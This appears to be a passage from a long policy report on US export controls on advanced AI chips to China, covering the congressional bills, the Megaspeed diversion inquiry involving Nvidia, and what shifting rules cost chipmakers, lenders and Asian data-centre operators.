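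Democrats have attacked the H200 licences. In a November letter on the Senate Finance Committee's website, Ron Wyden and Richard Neal wrote that the Commerce Department had approved sales to companies with ties to China's government and military. They added that some of the buyers were "cutout" companies with no physical presence at their listed addresses. Wyden and Neal were relying on press reports, and their claims are hard to check because licences are confidential. If they are right about the addresses, the department missed a problem that a site visit would have revealed.

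The administration responds that it protects security by capping volume, requiring a laboratory test, screening buyers and keeping the presumption of denial for Blackwell chips. However, outsiders cannot rule out that the prospect of payment influences officials' view of whether a sale is safe.

Some in the AI industry agree with the security critics. EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks the United States should not sell China powerful chips or the equipment to make them. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in that policy, because it competes with Chinese developers for customers and with other buyers for chips.

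### The chipmakers' objection

Nvidia mainly objects that the controls give a market to Huawei. Huang told senators that China should be able to buy earlier generations of chips so that it stays dependent on American technology, according to Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026), a Swedish news report. The usual reply is that Beijing has held back purchases of the chips that were supposed to create this dependence.

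In a closed-door interview with two House committees on 1 December, Huang accepted the need to combat smuggling and to have strong licensing rules for advanced chips, according to the Republican organisers' summary of one excerpt. The summary appears in the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Chairmen Moolenaar and Mast Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview* (2026). The dispute between Nvidia and Congress is therefore mostly about which chips the government should license, and to whom.

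The same summary states that Huang would sell chips to a company involved in a genocide if the sale were legal, which the Republicans took as a lack of concern for human rights. A kinder reading is that he thinks elected governments, not companies, should decide whom to boycott. He also repeatedly said that he would defer to the government on military uses of his chips, according to *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026), another account by the House Foreign Affairs Committee's Republican majority. This would be a better defence if Nvidia stayed out of the government's decisions, but the company campaigned against the AI Diffusion Rule, and Huang negotiated the terms of the H20 licences with the president.

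### The objection to the government's share

Free-market critics object to the state taking a share of private sales, and they would object even if the chips were harmless. An ordinary tax has a published rate that applies to everyone, so a company can plan for it. But Huang bargained the H20 charge down from 20 percent to 15. Such bargaining gives companies good reason to spend money on access to officials, and it puts smaller competitors without that access at a disadvantage. The worry extends beyond one chip because Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, presented the H20 deal as a model for other industries, and the government has since bought a tenth of Intel.

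A defender of the charge could reply that an export licence is valuable, and that governments sell other valuable permissions, such as radio frequencies and drilling rights. Without a charge, Nvidia's shareholders would get the whole benefit. But governments usually sell frequencies by auction, under a statute and with published rules. The H20 deal had no published rules. The tariff on the H200 is closer to that practice because its rate is public, although President Trump drew its two bands so narrowly that they cover little except two companies' chips.

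Opponents of the charge disagree about what should replace it. Free-market critics would generally allow the sales without the payment, while security critics would block them. A member of Congress who wants to abolish the charge can therefore find many allies, but far fewer of them would support any particular alternative.

### Beijing's objection

The Chinese government calls the controls containment, meaning an attempt to hold back China's development in general rather than to keep certain weapons from its army. American officials have given this charge some support by setting goals that were not limited to military uses. Jake Sullivan wanted "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips, and the January 2026 rule was meant to keep China's computing capabilities below those of the United States.

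The US government can answer that Chinese companies may still buy a wide range of American chips, including the millions of RTX Pro 5500 cards they ordered in 2026, and that China has its own controls on rare earths. The US restrictions are limited, and China uses similar ones, but controls on chips that can train any AI model still hold back shopping websites as well as arms manufacturers. "Containment" is a fair description if it means slowing a whole industry, but not if it means trying to stop China's economy from growing.

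### What the bills would change

At least four bills on chip exports had support from lawmakers in mid-November 2026, according to Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026). The table also lists the GAIN AI Act, which addresses a different complaint, that American buyers must compete with Chinese buyers for scarce chips.

| Bill | What it would do | Where it stood on 9 December 2026 |
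|---|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | Give Congress more power over exports of advanced AI chips, and bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months | In the negotiated defence bill |
| Chip Security Act | Require companies to track advanced AI chips | In the negotiated defence bill |
| Match Act | Restrict sales of chipmaking equipment, and press allies to stop maintaining tools in Chinese chip factories | In the negotiated defence bill |
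| Remote Access Security Act | Control access to chips through cloud services | Not one of the three bills in the package |
| GAIN AI Act | Give American buyers priority over Chinese ones | Not one of the three bills in the package |

The Republican senator Jim Banks has championed the AI Overwatch Act. The bill would temporarily ban sales of Blackwell chips to China and other countries of concern, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), an article based partly on Bloomberg's reporting. The ban would have little immediate effect on trade, because BIS already applies a presumption of denial to Blackwell chips for China. It would mainly affect negotiations. The president can currently offer Blackwell chips to Beijing whenever he likes, because BIS could drop its presumption with a new rule that takes effect in days. For the next year and a half,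 the act would require him to get Congress's agreement first.

The ban itself would not affect the H200. Nvidia could keep applying for licences to sell it to China, and the government could keep collecting its 25 percent.

Congress would get a more lasting power from another part of the proposal. The House version, H.R. 6875, would make certain licences depend on a joint resolution of Congress. A joint resolution must pass both chambers and then go to the president, who can veto it. How much power this gives Congress depends on what happens if Congress does nothing:

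- If a licence needs a resolution of approval, either chamber can stop the sale by not voting.
- If a licence goes ahead unless Congress passes a resolution of disapproval, opponents need a majority in both chambers. They then need two-thirds in both to overcome a veto, which is likely if the president wanted the sale.

Large arms sales already go ahead unless Congress blocks them, and Congress has found it very hard to stop one. In 2019 it passed three resolutions against sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Trump vetoed all three, and the Senate failed to override him. Congress can't avoid a presidential veto by letting one chamber block a licence, because the Supreme Court ruled in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that one-house vetoes are unconstitutional.

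Even a weak power of review would have some value, because the government would have to tell members of Congress about a licence before they could vote on it. At present, it rarely discloses licences.

**The Chip Security Act.** Tracking is meant to catch smuggling after a chip has left the seller. One method engineers have proposed uses the time a signal takes to travel. A trusted server sends a message to the chip, which signs its reply with a secret key so that no other device can answer for it. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds of the message being sent, the round trip is at most about 2,000 kilometres, so the chip is within about 1,000 kilometres of the server.

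Suppose a company claims that its chips are in Singapore, but they are really in Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometres away. A server in Singapore would wait at least 38 milliseconds for an answer:

2 × 3,800 km ÷ 200 km per millisecond = 38 milliseconds

A smuggler can delay a signal but can't speed it up, so a fast reply proves that a chip is nearby. A slow reply could mean either smuggling or a bad connection. A smuggler could also keep the chips offline, but the seller would then at least know which customers to investigate. The method shows where a chip is but not who is using it, so a Chinese company that rented chips in Singapore would pass the test.

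The Remote Access Security Act would deal with rented chips. BIS's November 2026 rule covers only data centres abroad, while a law that controlled access itself could also cover data centres in the United States. The rule has made the bill less urgent, but BIS could withdraw the rule as quickly as it issued it.

The GAIN AI Act would give American buyers priority for chips. This would partly repeat the January 2026 rule, which already requires exporters to certify that a sale to China won't delay any American customer's order. Unlike the rule, however, the act could be repealed only by Congress. When chips are plentiful, giving American buyers priority would do little to limit sales to China.

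The Match Act may be the bill in the package that most affects China's computing power over time, since Huawei's main constraint is its supply of chip dies. Chipmaking machines need regular maintenance, so ending that maintenance would limit factories China has already equipped, as well as future ones. But most of that effect would depend on allied governments, because several leading toolmakers are outside the United States.

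### Why the bills are in a defence bill

Supporters of the chip bills have attached them to the National Defense Authorization Act, which sets annual policy for the armed forces. Congress has passed this act every year for more than half a century. Trump vetoed the act for the 2021 fiscal year, and both chambers overrode him. A president who dislikes the chip provisions would therefore have to veto the whole defence bill to reject them, and Congress may override the veto.

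The Senate Armed Services Committee approved its version of the defence bill on 16 June 2026, and the House passed its own on 22 July. In November, the leaders of both parties in the House supported chip limits. The Straits Times' *US House Democratic leader says lawmakers need answers on Nvidia* (2026) reported that Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader, wanted the bill to include tougher rules on AI chips and equipment. Three days later Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker, said there was a growing consensus on limiting chip exports to China.

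Scott approved adding the three bills on 3 December, the day his committee questioned Huang. Faisal reports that Scott was the last lawmaker whose consent the package needed. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text on 8 December. The House Rules Committee was due to consider it the next day, before final votes in both chambers, so none of the three bills was law by then. Techkoll reports a concern that linking the defence bill to a temporary budget measure could increase the risk of a government shutdown.

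According to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026), the bills had been in the works for months, but fresh criticism of Huang and of Nvidia's compliance persuaded lawmakers to back the package, so the scandal affected the timing more than the content. When chip provisions are part of a defence bill, members get no separate final vote on them, so a large majority for the whole bill would be weak evidence of how many members support each control.

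### The Megaspeed investigations

Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore, has bought more than $4.8 billion of Nvidia's advanced chips since June 2024, according to a letter that Warren and another Democratic senator, Chris Coons, sent on 11 November (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). At $400,000 for a server with eight chips, that sum would buy about 96,000 chips, more than twice the number of H200s that Grunewald believes have entered mainland China under licence. US officials suspect Megaspeed of diverting chips to China, but no public evidence shows how many, if any, it sent there.

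Huang has acknowledged a close personal relationship with a Megaspeed executive at the time. Press reports in October and November, citing US officials, alleged that the executive was working for Chinese intelligence. Huang does not believe this and denies that the government gave him a defensive briefing about it, according to PBS News' *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang’s Senate testimony* (2026). Huang resigned on 12 November, and Nvidia reinstated him 11 days later.

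Congress is investigating how the government handled Megaspeed as well as what Nvidia did. Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026) outlines the inquiry in a log of allegations and official responses. Commerce Department investigators began examining Megaspeed in 2024. According to unnamed officials quoted in the *New York Times*, Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, contacted them in August 2025 and cited permission from Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS. The case later moved to the Justice Department at that department's request.

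Accounts of the result differ. Wyden and Neal wrote that the Commerce Department had reportedly suspended its inquiry after hearing from Nvidia, while Warren and Coons wrote that the inquiry had reportedly moved to the Justice Department and changed after those contacts. The Commerce Department says it acted "strictly by the book". By 1 December there were no public charges, and neither the FBI nor the Justice Department had confirmed that it was investigating.

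Another complaint is that the department did too little with what it knew. The Milwaukee Sun's *US Senate Banking Committee seeks Lutnick, Jensen's testimony* cites a CBS News report that the department had added no company to the Entity List since October 2025. It also cites an Axios report that Bessent confronted Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, in the White House Situation Room over the failure to list Megaspeed. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the lack of enforcement "the real scandal".

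The pause in new listings began in the same month as the trade truce with China, which suggests another possible explanation for the delay over Megaspeed. An administration trying to keep the truce had reason to avoid new listings whether or not Nvidia asked for anything.

Republicans and Democrats have both pursued the matter:

- **12 November:** Wyden and Neal ask the Commerce Department to preserve its records on the H200 sales and its communications with Nvidia.
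- **18 November:** Brett Guthrie, the Republican chairman of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, requests briefings from Nvidia and the Commerce Department.
- **1 and 2 December:** Two House committees question Huang for almost 12 hours and then question Teter.
- **3 December:** Huang testifies in public to the Senate Banking Committee.
- **17 December:** Lutnick is due to testify to the same committee, which has authorised a subpoena in case he does not come, according to Mollman and Feldman (2026), in *Jensen Huang hearing*.

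Huang's testimony added little about Megaspeed. Republicans on the House Foreign Affairs Committee wrote that he could not recall how many chips Nvidia had sold the company, what checks Nvidia had made or why it had stopped the sales. NPR's *Nvidia's Huang said 'I do not recall' 138 times* (2026) counted the phrase in the 253-page transcript. The head of a very large company may well not know the details of one customer, but Megaspeed was a big one, and Huang knew one of its executives personally.

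Nvidia says in its defence that it did not knowingly sell advanced chips to any company that diverted them to China, according to CBS News' *Read Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's opening statement to the Senate Banking Committee* (2026). Huang also pointed out that Nvidia sells chips to computer makers, which assemble and sell the finished machines. This arrangement makes diversion harder to detect, and it also makes it easier for Nvidia to meet a standard that rules out only knowing sales.

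### What the episode shows about influence

Huang had a conflict of interest whether or not the executive was a spy. The company he ran had to check whether its customers were diverting chips, and he had an undisclosed relationship with an executive of a customer under suspicion. Companies normally require a person in that position to disclose the relationship and stay out of decisions about the customer. Huang testified that Teter was responsible for export compliance and for checking customers, which may have kept Huang out of such decisions in practice. But Teter worked for Huang, and it was reportedly Teter who contacted the government's investigators.

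A company's lawyer may legitimately contact officials who are investigating one of its customers. Nvidia might have had useful information or wanted to know whether to stop selling. The contact would be improper if it was meant to protect the sales, but the public accounts do not include what Teter said.

The government's own conflict of interest is easier to document because much of it happened in public. Trump called for Huang's reinstatement the day before Nvidia announced it. He then said the attorney general had found no evidence of unlawful conduct (Orton, 2026, *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote*), though he also wanted Nvidia to continue its internal investigation of export compliance. Huang disclosed that Trump had called him twice while he was out of the job, and that Vice President JD Vance had offered to have officials reassure the board about his return.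 The administration was therefore helping to restore the head of a company that it licenses, collects money from and may be investigating. Its investigators would have reason to wonder whether a case against Nvidia was welcome.

None of this proves that Nvidia's influence produced the H200 licences. Trump and his advisers had argued for selling older chips on strategic grounds, and Huang had openly made the same case for years. Wyden and Neal stress that Trump reportedly learned of Huang's relationship in autumn 2025, before he approved the H200 sales that December. If so, he went ahead despite a warning, which raises questions about his judgement but does not show that anyone bought or coerced the decision. Lutnick's family finances are also under scrutiny, according to Outlook India's *Did Nvidia's Intervention Affect A US Investigation Into Suspected China Chip Diversion?* (2026), but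 that does not establish wrongdoing.

The episode does show how hard it is to detect improper influence under ECRA. Officials can grant a licence, leave a company off the Entity List or stop pursuing a case without publishing a reason, and courts can review very few of these decisions. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether a decision was made for good reasons or as a favour.

According to *Howard Lutnick’s Nvidia testimony* (Mollman, 2026), some lawmakers want to strip Lutnick of his authority over export controls, withhold money from his department or remove him. A White House official responded that Trump "maintains complete confidence in the secretary". Tom Cotton, the Republican chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, said something had gone "badly wrong" inside the Commerce Department and that Congress needed to find out who was responsible.

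The department's records should help show whether the Justice Department asked for the Megaspeed case before or after Nvidia contacted the investigators, which is the most important question. If it asked first, the transfer was probably routine. If the Commerce Department had already stopped work before the request came, officials will have to explain why. Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027 and can then subpoena those records without Republican support.

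## What changing rules cost companies

The bills in Congress would change the chip rules again, and companies lose money on such changes in two ways. They lose the sales that a rule forbids, and they lose more because they did not know the rule was coming or cannot tell how long it will last. Only the second loss comes from instability. Officials could cause a lot of it by imposing, dropping and reimposing a rule that blocks few chips, whereas a permanent ban announced years ahead would cause almost none.

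Officials who restrict a chip because they think it is dangerous knowingly accept the lost sales. They gain nothing from companies' uncertainty about the rules, except when a surprise restriction keeps buyers from stockpiling chips beforehand.

### When it pays to wait

Suppose a chipmaker can build stock for one foreign market. The stock costs 1 to make. It sells for 2 if exports stay open, and fetches 0.2 for parts if the government closes them. If p is the chance of closure, the average profit from building now is:

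2 × (1 − p) + 0.2 × p − 1 = 1 − 1.8p

This is above zero as long as p is below about 56 percent (1 ÷ 1.8).

The company could also wait until it knows what the government will do. By then newer chips are on sale, so its own would sell for a tenth less, or 1.8. If exports stay open, it builds and earns 0.8. If they close, it builds nothing and loses nothing. The average profit from waiting is:

0.8 × (1 − p)

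The two options are equally good when p is 20 percent. Above that, waiting is better, so between 20 and 56 percent the company delays an investment that would be profitable on average. The last column below shows the cost of uncertainty, which is the difference between the company's average earnings from the better option and what they would be if it knew the outcome from the start.

| Chance of closure | Build now | Wait | If it knew from the start | Cost of the restriction | Cost of not knowing |
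|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| 20% | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| 40% | 0.28 | 0.48 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.12 |
| 60% | −0.08 | 0.32 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.08 |

The cost of the restriction keeps rising as closure becomes more likely. The cost of uncertainty peaks when the chance of closure is 20 percent and then falls, because a company that is nearly sure of closure faces little uncertainty.

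The example assumes that the company cares only about its average profit, can estimate the chance of closure, and loses no customers to competitors while it waits. It also assumes that waiting brings certainty, which is the least realistic assumption. The government reversed its policy on the H20 within about three months, so if a company had waited for the April 2025 decision before making its plans, those plans would have been based on an outdated policy by July.

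Profit margins also change the result, and an unstable rule deters companies with thin margins first. Nvidia's gross margin of about 71 percent means that stock costing 1 sells for about 3.5. At that price, with the other assumptions unchanged, building stock is profitable on average up to a 76 percent chance of closure, and waiting is better only when the chance is above 30 percent. For a company that sells the same stock for 1.3, those figures are 27 and 14 percent.

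### The write-downs of 2025

Nvidia had been selling the H20 chip for more than a year with the previous administration's approval, and had built a large stock of it when the government's letter arrived on 9 April 2025. In Nvidia's *Q1 2026 Earnings Call* (2025), finance chief Colette Kress said the new requirement came with no grace period for selling existing stock.

Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion for H20 stock it could no longer sell and for supplies it had committed to buy. Without the charge, its adjusted gross margin for the quarter would have been 71.3 percent instead of 61.0 percent, and its adjusted earnings per share 96 cents instead of 81. It also could not ship $2.5 billion of H20s that quarter and expected to lose about $8 billion of sales in the next quarter.

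The lost sales were mainly due to the restriction itself, but much of the $4.5 billion charge was due to the lack of notice. With three months' notice, Nvidia could have sold a good part of the stock at a profit, but those chips would have gone to Chinese buyers, which the government was trying to prevent. The two amounts can't be added together, because the lost sales are revenue rather than profit and some of the stock Nvidia wrote down would have filled those orders.

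Nvidia first expected a charge of up to $5.5 billion, and Kress said the final figure was lower because the company could reuse some materials. The saving was about 18 percent of the original estimate, close to the 0.2 in the example. The next quarter, Nvidia reported about $650 million in H20 sales outside China, where Kress had said the chip had no market. It also released $180 million of its reserves, or 4 percent of the charge.

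AMD lost less and recovered a larger share of its loss. It recorded charges of about $800 million in the second quarter of 2025 on the MI308, its chip for China. In the fourth quarter it sold about $390 million of MI308s there and reversed about $360 million of the charges. Reversing a policy can therefore undo part of a write-down if the goods are not obsolete and customers still want them.

Washington agreed within a few months to license Nvidia's H20 again, but most of the orders did not return. Beijing was discouraging purchases, and by early 2026 Nvidia had earned only about $60 million under the licences, less than 1 percent of the sales it had expected to lose in a single quarter.

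### Sales that Nvidia stopped forecasting

In August 2025, Nvidia responded by leaving H20 sales to China out of its forecast, although it thought sales of up to $5 billion were possible, Fortune reported. By then, quarterly sales to customers with a billing address in China had fallen to $2.8 billion, from $3.7 billion a year earlier.

Nvidia continued to assume no revenue from data-centre chips in China after the government opened case-by-case review for the H200. It made this assumption in its forecast for the quarter to April 2026, in its next outlook and in its August outlook. Licensed sales then reached $2.4 billion in the quarter covered by the August outlook.

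| Quarter ending | Nvidia's total revenue | Sales of H20s or H200-generation chips to China |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | $44.1 billion | $4.6 billion before the letter of 9 April |
| July 2025 | $46.7 billion | None |
| October 2025 | $57.0 billion | About $50 million |
| January 2026 | $68.1 billion | Almost none |
| April 2026 | $81.6 billion | None in the forecast |
| July 2026 | $96.2 billion | None in the forecast |
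| October 2026 | $115.8 billion | $2.4 billion, with none in the forecast |
| January 2027 (forecast) | $130 billion | None in the forecast |

The $2.4 billion was about 2 percent of that quarter's revenue. Nvidia had forecast $108 billion, plus or minus 2 percent, and would have exceeded the top of that range without any licensed sales. Treating China as a windfall protects shareholders from bad surprises, but it also gives Nvidia less reason to plan for Chinese customers, who in turn can't count on its supply.

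### The halt of November 2026

On 17 November 2026, Kress told investors that Nvidia was no longer shipping licensed H200-generation chips to China and had no current plans to ship more. She did not explain why or say whether the halt was permanent, Reuters reported.

Several explanations fit the timing. Beijing was withholding approval for large imports, and about 600,000 H200s were reportedly waiting in Hong Kong. Jensen Huang, who had lobbied for the sales, had resigned five days earlier. BIS had filed its remote-access rule for public inspection the day before the call, as Morrison Foerster notes. In its article on the results, *英伟达停止向中国出售H200芯片 三季度业绩超预期* (2026), the Chinese business magazine Caixin thought the new management was clearly more cautious about China and reported that Nvidia's board had set up a committee to oversee national security and export controls.

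The lost sales therefore can't be counted as a cost of unstable American rules. Nvidia may have stopped because of Beijing's import limits, which would have had the same effect under a stable licensing policy, or because it feared that Congress or BIS would soon withdraw the licences. The halt would be an example of what instability costs only in the second case. Huang's return less than a week later did not show which reason was the real one.

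Whoever owns the roughly $16 billion of chips in Hong Kong has a more certain problem, because the chips are losing value as newer ones come out. Like the chipmaker that built early, the owners rely on Washington's permission, but they are also waiting for Beijing's.

### Why Nvidia has grown anyway

In May 2025 Kress said that losing the Chinese market, which she expected to reach nearly $50 billion, would seriously harm Nvidia's business. Nvidia lost most of its data-centre sales in China, but its quarterly revenue rose 103 percent in the year to October 2026 and its net income roughly doubled to $65.3 billion.

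Nvidia might have grown faster without the controls, so its strong growth does not show that they cost it nothing. Capturing the whole $50 billion Chinese market would have added about $12.5 billion a quarter, or 11 percent of its October 2026 revenue. The loss is probably smaller, because Nvidia could not have won every order. While demand exceeds supply, it can also use much of the factory capacity it would have used for China to supply other customers.

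Nvidia shows little sign of holding back investment because of changing rules. Its commitments to suppliers rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in one quarter, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). It is building up supply well ahead of demand for markets it thinks are unlikely to close, but none for the one market whose closure it can't predict.

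Nvidia's research spending didn't fall either. In the quarter of the H20 charge, it spent $4.0 billion on research and development, 47 percent more than a year earlier. One quarter is weak evidence, since companies set research budgets well in advance, but total operating expenses were up another 57 percent in the year to October 2026. Huang's warning was about the longer run, so a few quarters of record revenue can't disprove it. He argued on the same call that the platform that wins China is positioned to lead globally.

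Nvidia is also unusual in having high margins and customers who will buy nearly everything it can make. A smaller supplier that loses its main Chinese customer may have no other buyer.

### What economists have measured

*Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known study of such suppliers. The economists, from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and elsewhere, looked at American companies whose Chinese customers BIS had put on its restricted lists. Their Liberty Street Economics blog post on the study, *The Anatomy of Export Controls*, lists semiconductors, telecommunications and AI among the sectors at the centre of such controls.

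To measure the effect on share prices they used an event study, which compares a share's movement with what the rest of the market would lead one to expect:

abnormal return = actual return − expected return

Nvidia's shares fell about 6.9 percent on 16 April 2025, the day after it disclosed the H20 requirement, while the Nasdaq index fell 3.1 percent. If Nvidia normally moves one and a half times as much as the index, its expected fall was about 4.6 percent. The abnormal return, which is the difference between the actual and expected returns, was therefore a loss of a little over 2 percent. Researchers add up abnormal returns over several days and many companies, because other news can easily outweigh the effect on one company on one day.

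Suppliers whose customers BIS listed showed no abnormal returns in the ten days before the listing, but their shares fell afterward, according to *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling*. This suggests that the listing caused the fall and that investors had not expected it. The affected suppliers lost $130 billion in market value, or about $857 million each on average. Their profitability, employment and bank lending also fell, according to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Decoupling from China?* (2024). The researchers found no evidence that the suppliers replaced the lost business by moving supply chains home or to friendly countries.

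In a revised version of their paper, Crosignani, Silva and colleagues conclude that export controls impose significant costs on the American companies that produce the technologies the controls are meant to protect. This is strong evidence that restrictions are costly, but weaker evidence that changing the rules is. A supplier's shares fall after a listing mainly because it has lost a customer, and they would fall even if everyone were certain the listing was permanent.

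Affected suppliers were also more likely to end relationships with Chinese customers that BIS had not listed, even though the law did not require it. This result comes closer to measuring the effect of uncertainty. The suppliers may have feared that BIS would list those customers next, or that their goods would reach a listed company through resale. Either way, they gave up legal business because they couldn't tell what the rules prohibited or would later prohibit. But the study cannot show how much of the $130 billion came from such caution.

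*Navigating Geoeconomic Risk*, by Crosignani, Han and Macchiavelli, traces the effects of the same kind of shock on American mutual funds. Funds that held shares in affected suppliers had lower returns and more volatility, and their managers responded by selling shares in companies that export to China. The managers were reacting partly to what might happen next, so the study also captures some of the effect of uncertainty. But the initial shock was again a new restriction rather than a reversal.

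Isolating the effect of instability requires a case in which the threat of a new rule changed but the rule itself did not. China's entry into the World Trade Organization in 2001 is such a case, though it involved tariffs rather than export controls. Before then, the United States charged ordinary tariffs on Chinese goods, but each year Congress could end that treatment. Entry removed the threat and left the tariffs almost unchanged. In a 2017 study, Kyle Handley and Nuno Limão estimated that removing the threat accounted for more than a third of the growth in China's exports to the United States from 2000 to 2005. Their figure covers thousands of ordinary goods and doesn't carry over to a few chip companies, but the study does show that a threat can suppress trade even if nobody carries it out.

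The H20 restriction, which the government imposed and later lifted, probably can't serve as a similar test, because share price moves on two single days are too noisy to measure so small an effect. Nvidia's shares rose about 4 percent on the day it announced that sales would resume, when the Nasdaq hardly moved. On these figures, shareholders gained slightly from the restriction and its reversal combined, which is hard to believe. Investors also seem to have absorbed the bad news quickly. When Nvidia reported the $4.5 billion charge in May, its shares rose on the results as a whole, according to Fox Business' *Nvidia shares rise on strong Q1 earnings, despite export control headwinds*.

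### Lenders and data centres after the November 2026 rule

Data-centre companies in Asia are more exposed to rule changes than Nvidia, because they borrow heavily to serve a few large customers. Only 16 percent of data centres in South-East Asia belong to the companies that use them, according to *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls* (Garcia Herrero, 2026). Bank loans finance most of the others. So when BIS began to require licences for five more countries and for large-scale remote access by Chinese companies, banks had to ask whether their borrowers could still legally get chips.

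Many lenders hesitated. *US Chip Curbs Freeze Billions in Asian Data Centre Loans* (Faisal, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report of 25 November that four loans worth $7.8 billion faced delays, extra reviews or missing lenders. The details of the first three loans below, and of a loan in Thailand that is probably the fourth, come from *美AI芯片新规重挫亚洲数据中心融资 数百亿贷款骤停* (2026), published by the Chinese financial site CFi.CN. Details of the other two loans come from a Reuters report published by AsiaOne, *New US chip curbs prompt tighter bank scrutiny* (2026).

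| Borrower | Loan | What has happened |
|---|---|---|
| Bridge Data Centres, owned by Bain Capital | $6.6 billion | Lenders have postponed their checks |
| Aolani, Singapore | $480 million | Banks are asking further questions |
| Digital Halo, backed by Partners Group | $372 million | One bank has pulled out |
| A data centre in Thailand | $300 million | A private credit fund has pulled out |
| Zankore, Indonesia | Up to $3.1 billion | The lenders' efforts to bring in other banks have stalled |
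| PaleBlueDot, for a site in South Korea | About $600 million | Lenders are asking whether it needs a licence |

These loans come to about $11.5 billion. None of the reports describes a cancelled deal. Lenders began to hesitate before BIS had publicly refused anyone a licence under the new rule, so they were reacting to what it might do. Zankore's lenders, for example, are weighing the possibility that the government will delay, refuse or later withdraw a licence. This is about the closest thing so far to evidence of what uncertainty over the chip controls costs on its own, although the banks may have predicted correctly that BIS will refuse licences.

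Zankore is a joint project of Nvidia, Nokia and the telecoms company Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison, so its difficulties don't come from Chinese ownership. Its lenders are asking whether the chips can legally be used in Indonesia. The New York Fed researchers saw something similar when suppliers dropped Chinese customers that weren't on any list.

SemiAnalysis puts the total higher. It has tracked $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies have delayed or cancelled since the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI, which does not separate the delays from the cancellations. If all of the business were late, and lateness cost a tenth of its value as in the example, the loss would be about $1.3 billion. If customers had cancelled all of it, the lost revenue would be the full $12.58 billion. That figure is close to the sum of the loans in the table, but the similarity does not confirm either total.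 Loans and customer orders are different things, and some projects probably appear in both.

Some of the disruption is an ordinary effect of restriction. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to halt shipments of AI servers to the four South-East Asian countries, and that Dell and Supermicro told customers they could not deliver servers already on order. Data-centre operators that had signed Chinese tenants were reportedly trying to sell their Nvidia chips. Working chips resell for much more than H20s with no market, so these operators may recover more than the chipmaker in the example, though they could do worse if they all try to sell at once.

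Investors have hesitated too. DayOne, ByteDance's largest data-centre supplier, paused its plan to list in the United States, CFi.CN reports, and bidders for data-centre portfolios in South-East Asia may lower their offers. American private equity firms own four of the region's ten largest operators and are considering selling all four, according to Garcia Herrero, so American investors would bear part of the loss.

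In Malaysia, data centres and cloud computing made up 35 percent of the investment the government approved in the first nine months of 2026. Samuel Tan, a property consultant there, said that capital had "become more selective" but had not fled, according to Mustaffa (2026), in *'Sudden chill amid a boom'*. An unnamed former manager of a Malaysian project guessed that up to half of the future capacity that operators in South-East Asia have signed for may never be built. He also said that operators reserve more electricity than they are sure to need in order to lock in the price, which is a reason to expect cancellations even without the rule.

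Borrowers in the Asia-Pacific region raised $36.9 billion for data centres between the start of 2026 and 2 December, 45 percent more than in 2025. Nearly all of that borrowing took place before the rule, so lending in the first months of 2027 will be a better guide to the rule's effect. Bankers told Reuters that they were being more careful but were not withdrawing. Nvidia may reduce the effect, because it has offered some customers financial guarantees and promises to rent computing power, which lower the lenders' risk.

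### The cost of compliance

Even operators that get a licence have new work to do. Morrison Foerster advises them to review their customer checks, their contracts and their risk of enforcement action. Because BIS adds up the computing power of linked sites, companies with several data centres may also have to decide whether to separate the machines that serve Chinese customers from the rest.

Lenders are adding conditions. Manoj Purush, a lawyer at Reed Smith in Singapore, told Reuters that banks may require a borrower to show a US licence before it can draw money to buy chips. Operators may in turn ask customers to say who will use the computing power, report changes in ownership and help with licence applications.

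No public estimate of the total cost of this work appears to exist, but for many operators the delay probably costs more than the lawyers. Suppose an operator has borrowed $500 million at 8 percent interest for a building, and its chips arrive 90 days late:

$500 million × 8% × 90 ÷ 365 = about $10 million

It pays this interest while earning nothing from the chips, and it may also owe money for reserved electricity and construction. Purush points out that an operator that loses a major customer altogether would still have to pay such costs, which could exceed any exit fee the customer pays.

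These costs fall most heavily on small operators. A large cloud company can spread its legal work over hundreds of sites, and one with a US parent company is exempt from the new licence requirement for the five countries. The rule may therefore move business from Asian operators to American ones, whether or not BIS intended it to.

### How Chinese buyers hedge

Chinese companies rented about 23 percent of the country's AI computing power abroad in 2026, according to an Institute for Progress estimate that Garcia Herrero cites. About two-thirds of that comes from South-East Asia, so data centres there supply roughly 15 percent of China's total. Garcia Herrero estimates that 32 percent of the capacity now running in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia has links to China. Outsiders don't know who many of the other tenants are, and if all of those were Chinese, she estimates the share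 would be 63 percent. She is the chief economist for the region at Natixis, which lends to Zankore, so her employer has a stake in how the rule turns out.

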